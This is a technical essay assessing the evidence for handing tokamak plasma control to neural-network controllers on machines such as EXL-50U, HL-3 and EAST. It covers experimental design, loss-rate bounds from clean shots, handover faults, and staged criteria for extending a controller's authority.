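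Their simulations offer some independent support, because there each controller faced the same plasma over the same period:

| Controller, in simulation | Coil voltage (V) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 35.7 | 6.67 |
| Network | 24.4 | 14.14 |
| Network with an added integral term | 30.3 | 3.06 |

In simulation, both versions of the network used less voltage than PID, which matches the result on the machine, but this support is weaker than it looks. The simulated PID had a filter on its derivative term and an integral time of 5 ms, while the team gives an integral time of 0.4 ms for the law used in experiments. To make the simulated PID loop resemble the recorded one, the team also had to multiply the simulated height signal by 2.6 for one shot and 2.3 for another, but the comparison in the table used a factor of 1.2.

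Lower voltage isn't always an advantage, either. Without the integral term, the simulated network used less control effort than PID but had twice the error, which may mean only that it corrected the plasma's position less strongly. It is unclear from the paper which version ran on the machine. The target height rose by 50 mm and came back in the simulations but stayed at zero in the seven shots, so those shots can't show how either controller would recover a plasma that had moved a long way.

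The claim of similar accuracy needs its own test, since errors of 1 mm and 5 mm both fall within the quoted range. The test should use the difference in error within each shot. If the seven differences averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the 95% interval for the true average would be ±2.45 × 1/√7, or about ±0.9 mm. With a standard deviation of 3 mm, it would be ±2.8 mm, and a team could fail to detect that the network was clearly worse. The team should therefore decide before the session how large a difference it will accept.

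The paper describes the seven shots as representative but doesn't say how they were chosen from the "more than ten" takeovers, so selection may also have biased the comparison. Suppose there were eleven takeovers and the network used more voltage in the other four. It would then have used less voltage in seven of eleven, and a result at least that favorable would happen by chance 27% of the time. Nothing suggests that this happened, and publishing the voltages for every takeover would settle the question.

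### Swapping the order

The easiest check is to look at archived shots in which PID stayed in control throughout, of which there must be many. If the coil voltage usually drops between the two periods in those shots too, the order of the periods explains at least part of the result.

A better design varies the order. Let c be the effect of using the network instead of PID, and o the change from the first period to the second that would happen anyway. The difference in voltage, network minus PID, is then

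- c + o in shots where PID goes first
- c − o in shots where the network goes first

Averaging the two gives c. If the difference were −12 V with PID first and −4 V with the network first, using the network would lower the voltage by 8 V and running second would lower it by 4 V. Tossing a coin before each shot to choose the order keeps it from depending on anything the team has noticed about the day. With only seven shots, a coin can easily give six of one order and one of the other, so it is safer to group the shots in pairs and randomise which order comes first in each pair.

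Another design could compare the two controllers within a single shot, with PID controlling the plasma for 50 ms, the network for 100 ms and PID again for 50 ms. The average time is then the same for both controllers' data, so a linear trend cancels out of the comparison. This takes no more handovers than the EXL-50U team already made, since they returned control to the conventional system after each window. The whole sequence would have to fit into the steady part of the discharge.

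In either design, the incoming controller starts with the plasma and coil currents that the other one left. Engineers can exclude the first 10 or 20 ms after each switch from the accuracy comparison, but they should report that interval separately, because a rough handover is itself a reason not to move to the next stage.

### What happened after the scored window

In shot 20177, the network stayed in control until 750 ms. During its first 100 ms, the current was nearly steady and the plasma stayed close to its target. Then the current began to ramp down, the plasma drifted away from the target and its oscillation grew. The seven-shot comparison ends at 650 ms, so it includes the first 100 ms but not the later drift and growing oscillation.

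Xing and colleagues attribute the degradation to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. That is plausible, since the network was not updated as the plasma changed. But they show no matching ramp-down under PID control, which might have degraded too.

After 750 ms the plasma moved a long way vertically, but the team excludes this motion from its claim. That is fair for a claim about tracking accuracy but too narrow for a decision about control authority, because any takeover that ends before the shot does requires a handover back to PID. The motion could have come from the ramp-down, the state in which the network left the plasma, or the way PID restarted. This PID controller calculates each voltage as a change from the previous one, so the command jumps at the handover if PID starts from its own last voltage instead of the network's.

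The team also tested a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller calculated from a simplified model of the plasma. The LQR was in control from 200 to 800 ms in shot 19727, and the plasma left its target after that window too, which makes the network a less likely cause.

### The same network on HL-3, with two different endings

Work on HL-3, a tokamak at the Southwestern Institute of Physics in Chengdu, shows how much handing back control can matter. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that sets the voltages of 17 coils a thousand times a second. The team limited each coil's voltage change to 20 V per millisecond. Unlike the magnetic controllers on TCV and DIII-D, the network took over gradually, as the PCS blended its commands with those of the PID controller and raised the network's weight linearly.

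In the first series, the team capped the control window at 100 ms, with a 10 ms blend at each end. Three shots gave usable results. The network worked as intended, but the plasma frequently disrupted after PID resumed control. The team attributes the disruptions to the conventional loops, including a fast vertical system that was still under development.

Once that system was in routine use, the team tried the same network again. It controlled three shots, for 100, 260 and 400 ms, and none disrupted. The first series would have passed and justified longer windows straight away if the team had judged it only by what happened inside the window. It isn't certain that the new vertical system caused the improvement, because the team had also lengthened the blends to 30 ms.

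Two other features of this campaign deserve copying. In shot 12777, the team froze all the coil voltages for 30 ms at the end of the network's window, and the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. This showed that the plasma needed active control to stay steady, which a short window can't show on its own. The team also accounted for all 13 shots in the two series. The network never took over in seven of them, because four failed to form a plasma and three began to ramp down too early. The network had no influence on these failures, so leaving them out doesn't make its results look better than they were.

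A newer HL-3 policy, which can follow targets it did not meet in training, has so far run only in simulation (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*). The published work on WEST, a tokamak in southern France, is also limited to simulation. *Deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on WEST* (Kerboua-Benlarbi, Nouailletas and colleagues, 2023) presents a training system built around a plasma simulator, and *Magnetic control of WEST plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* reports results from the same simulator. Neither paper describes a takeover on the machine.

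### How many clean shots are enough?

A run of shots without a loss sets an upper limit on how often losses happen. If each shot independently has a probability p of losing the plasma, the chance of n clean shots in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean shots, no losses | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
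| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten clean takeovers are therefore compatible with a controller that loses one plasma in four. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 shots with no losses, or 93 with one loss.

Whether 26% is alarming depends on how the existing system performs. On EXL-50U, 38% of all shots disrupted in the period that the team surveyed. Suppose, for illustration, that a shot lasts 600 ms and the risk is spread evenly over it. A controller no better than the existing system would then have a 0.62^(1/6), or about 92%, chance of getting through any 100 ms window, and about a 45% chance of getting through ten. Showing with the same confidence that the network's loss rate was below the 8% per window in this example would take 38 clean windows.

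The network could collect more than 59 windows without any dedicated discharges if it took over for 100 ms in a quarter of the shots in a 251-shot campaign.

This arithmetic counts each shot only as a pass or a failure, which ignores what engineers know about the plasma. Ten shots in which the plasma was never displaced by more than 8 mm, on a loop known to recover from 50 mm, are much stronger evidence than ten shots recorded only as passes. Recording the largest displacement and the largest voltage in each window therefore makes a small sample more informative. But this comparison requires a measured recovery limit, and the controller may eventually lose the plasma to a kind of disturbance that didn't occur in any of the ten shots.

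### Ten shots from one session are not ten independent tests

The formula assumes that each shot is an independent sample, but shots from one session usually share the same sensor calibration, wall condition, coil wiring, software and target. If a sensor drifts next month, none of today's shots will have tested the controller against that drift.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With m shots per session and a correlation ρ between the outcomes within a session, n shots are worth about

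n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take ρ = 0.5 as an example. Ten shots from a single session then count as 1.8, and the upper bound on the loss rate rises from 26% to about 81%. Ten shots spread over five sessions count as 6.7, for a bound of about 36%. Unfortunately, ten successes can't reveal what ρ is, because nothing varied.

The seven EXL-50U comparisons fall between shots 20150 and 20179, so they probably shared most of these conditions. Subbotin and colleagues based their error statistics on 11 DIII-D shots with the same target shape and plasma current. HL-3 has only six windows, but they come from two series about 6,000 shot numbers apart, so the team could see that the same network could be followed by disruptions in one period and not in another.

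### Slow faults and new scenarios

A test can reveal only the faults that have time to appear during it. Wang and Wang's *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak* describes a network trained in two-second simulated runs to control the plasma's shape and current on EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei. The fast control coils stayed under separate control. In shot 152246, the network took over at 3 seconds and quickly reduced the errors. It was still in control 2.06 seconds later, when the current in one coil passed 12.5 kA and the machine's protection ended the discharge.

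A 100 ms test would have passed. If the coil current rose steadily, it would have covered only 5% of the distance to its limit in that time. Engineers could still have seen the problem coming from the log, by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of rise to get the time left. A coil that starts 5 kA below its limit and gains 250 A in 100 ms will, at that rate, reach the limit two seconds after the start.

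Wang and Wang then changed how the network received its X-point errors, partly with a filter that makes a steady error fade over about 0.7 seconds. Shot 152845 ran to completion. Its shape error was almost unchanged, rising from 2.13 to 2.18 cm, but the error in the magnetic field at the X-point more than tripled, probably because the network no longer kept increasing its current commands to remove an error that had faded from its input. The team calls the change provisional. For commissioning purposes, the change also produced a different controller, whose accuracy had to be measured again.

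Success in one scenario only partly carries over to another. The EAST network, trained around a plasma current of 250 kA, kept control at 350 kA, but the shape error grew to 5.15 cm. On EXL-50U, control deteriorated within a single shot when the current went from steady to ramp-down. Even 59 clean windows at steady current would put no bound on the loss rate during a ramp-down, because none of them included one.

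Simulation can help a team choose which new conditions to try first, but it can't replace the trial. Tracey and colleagues found that the policy with the better simulated score had the larger shape error on TCV.

### Evidence for each increase in authority

None of these teams appears to have published pass criteria for giving a network more authority. The criteria proposed below are inferred from faults that occurred during the campaigns, and the numbers would differ between machines.

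| Increase in authority | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| From shadow running to a first short window | Live commands match an offline copy, no cycle is late, and the loop stays stable in simulation with more delay than the team measured. The return to the operating controller works in the same simulation. |
| From a short window to a longer one | Several windows are clean, and so is the period after each return. They come from at least two sessions. No coil current is heading for its limit within the longer window. |
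| Switching off a conventional loop | The network recovers from a small deliberate displacement. The team knows the vertical growth rate and first switches the loop off briefly, with an automatic return. |
| A new scenario, such as ramp-down, higher current or more heating | A short window in the new scenario passes the same tests, with the inputs inside the range used in training. |
| Routine use | The upper bound on the loss rate, counting every takeover, is no worse than the operating controller's rate over the same part of the discharge. |

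The more harm an error could do, the more evidence is needed. On a machine that routinely survives disruptions, it would be absurd to require 59 clean shots before the first 100 ms window, because the network can only produce those shots by taking over. The first window needs evidence that the code, signals and timing are right. A bound on the loss rate becomes important when the network is about to control plasmas that other people depend on.

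A team should also define in advance what counts as a loss. A sensible definition would include any disruption within the window or within a fixed time after it, say 200 ms, unless the record clearly shows an unrelated cause. Under that rule, the disruptions in HL-3's first series would count against the takeover procedure, though not necessarily against the network. This distinction helps the team decide what to repair, but the controller should not get more authority until the repair is made.

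When a controller changes, some of the evidence from earlier shots no longer applies. HL-3's two series used the same weights, so they can be added together as evidence of how the network behaves inside its window. The DIII-D team trained new networks between its sessions, so clean shots from the first session are weak evidence of how often the later controllers would lose a plasma. Those shots are still good evidence about whatever did not change, such as the signal wiring and the speed of the code.
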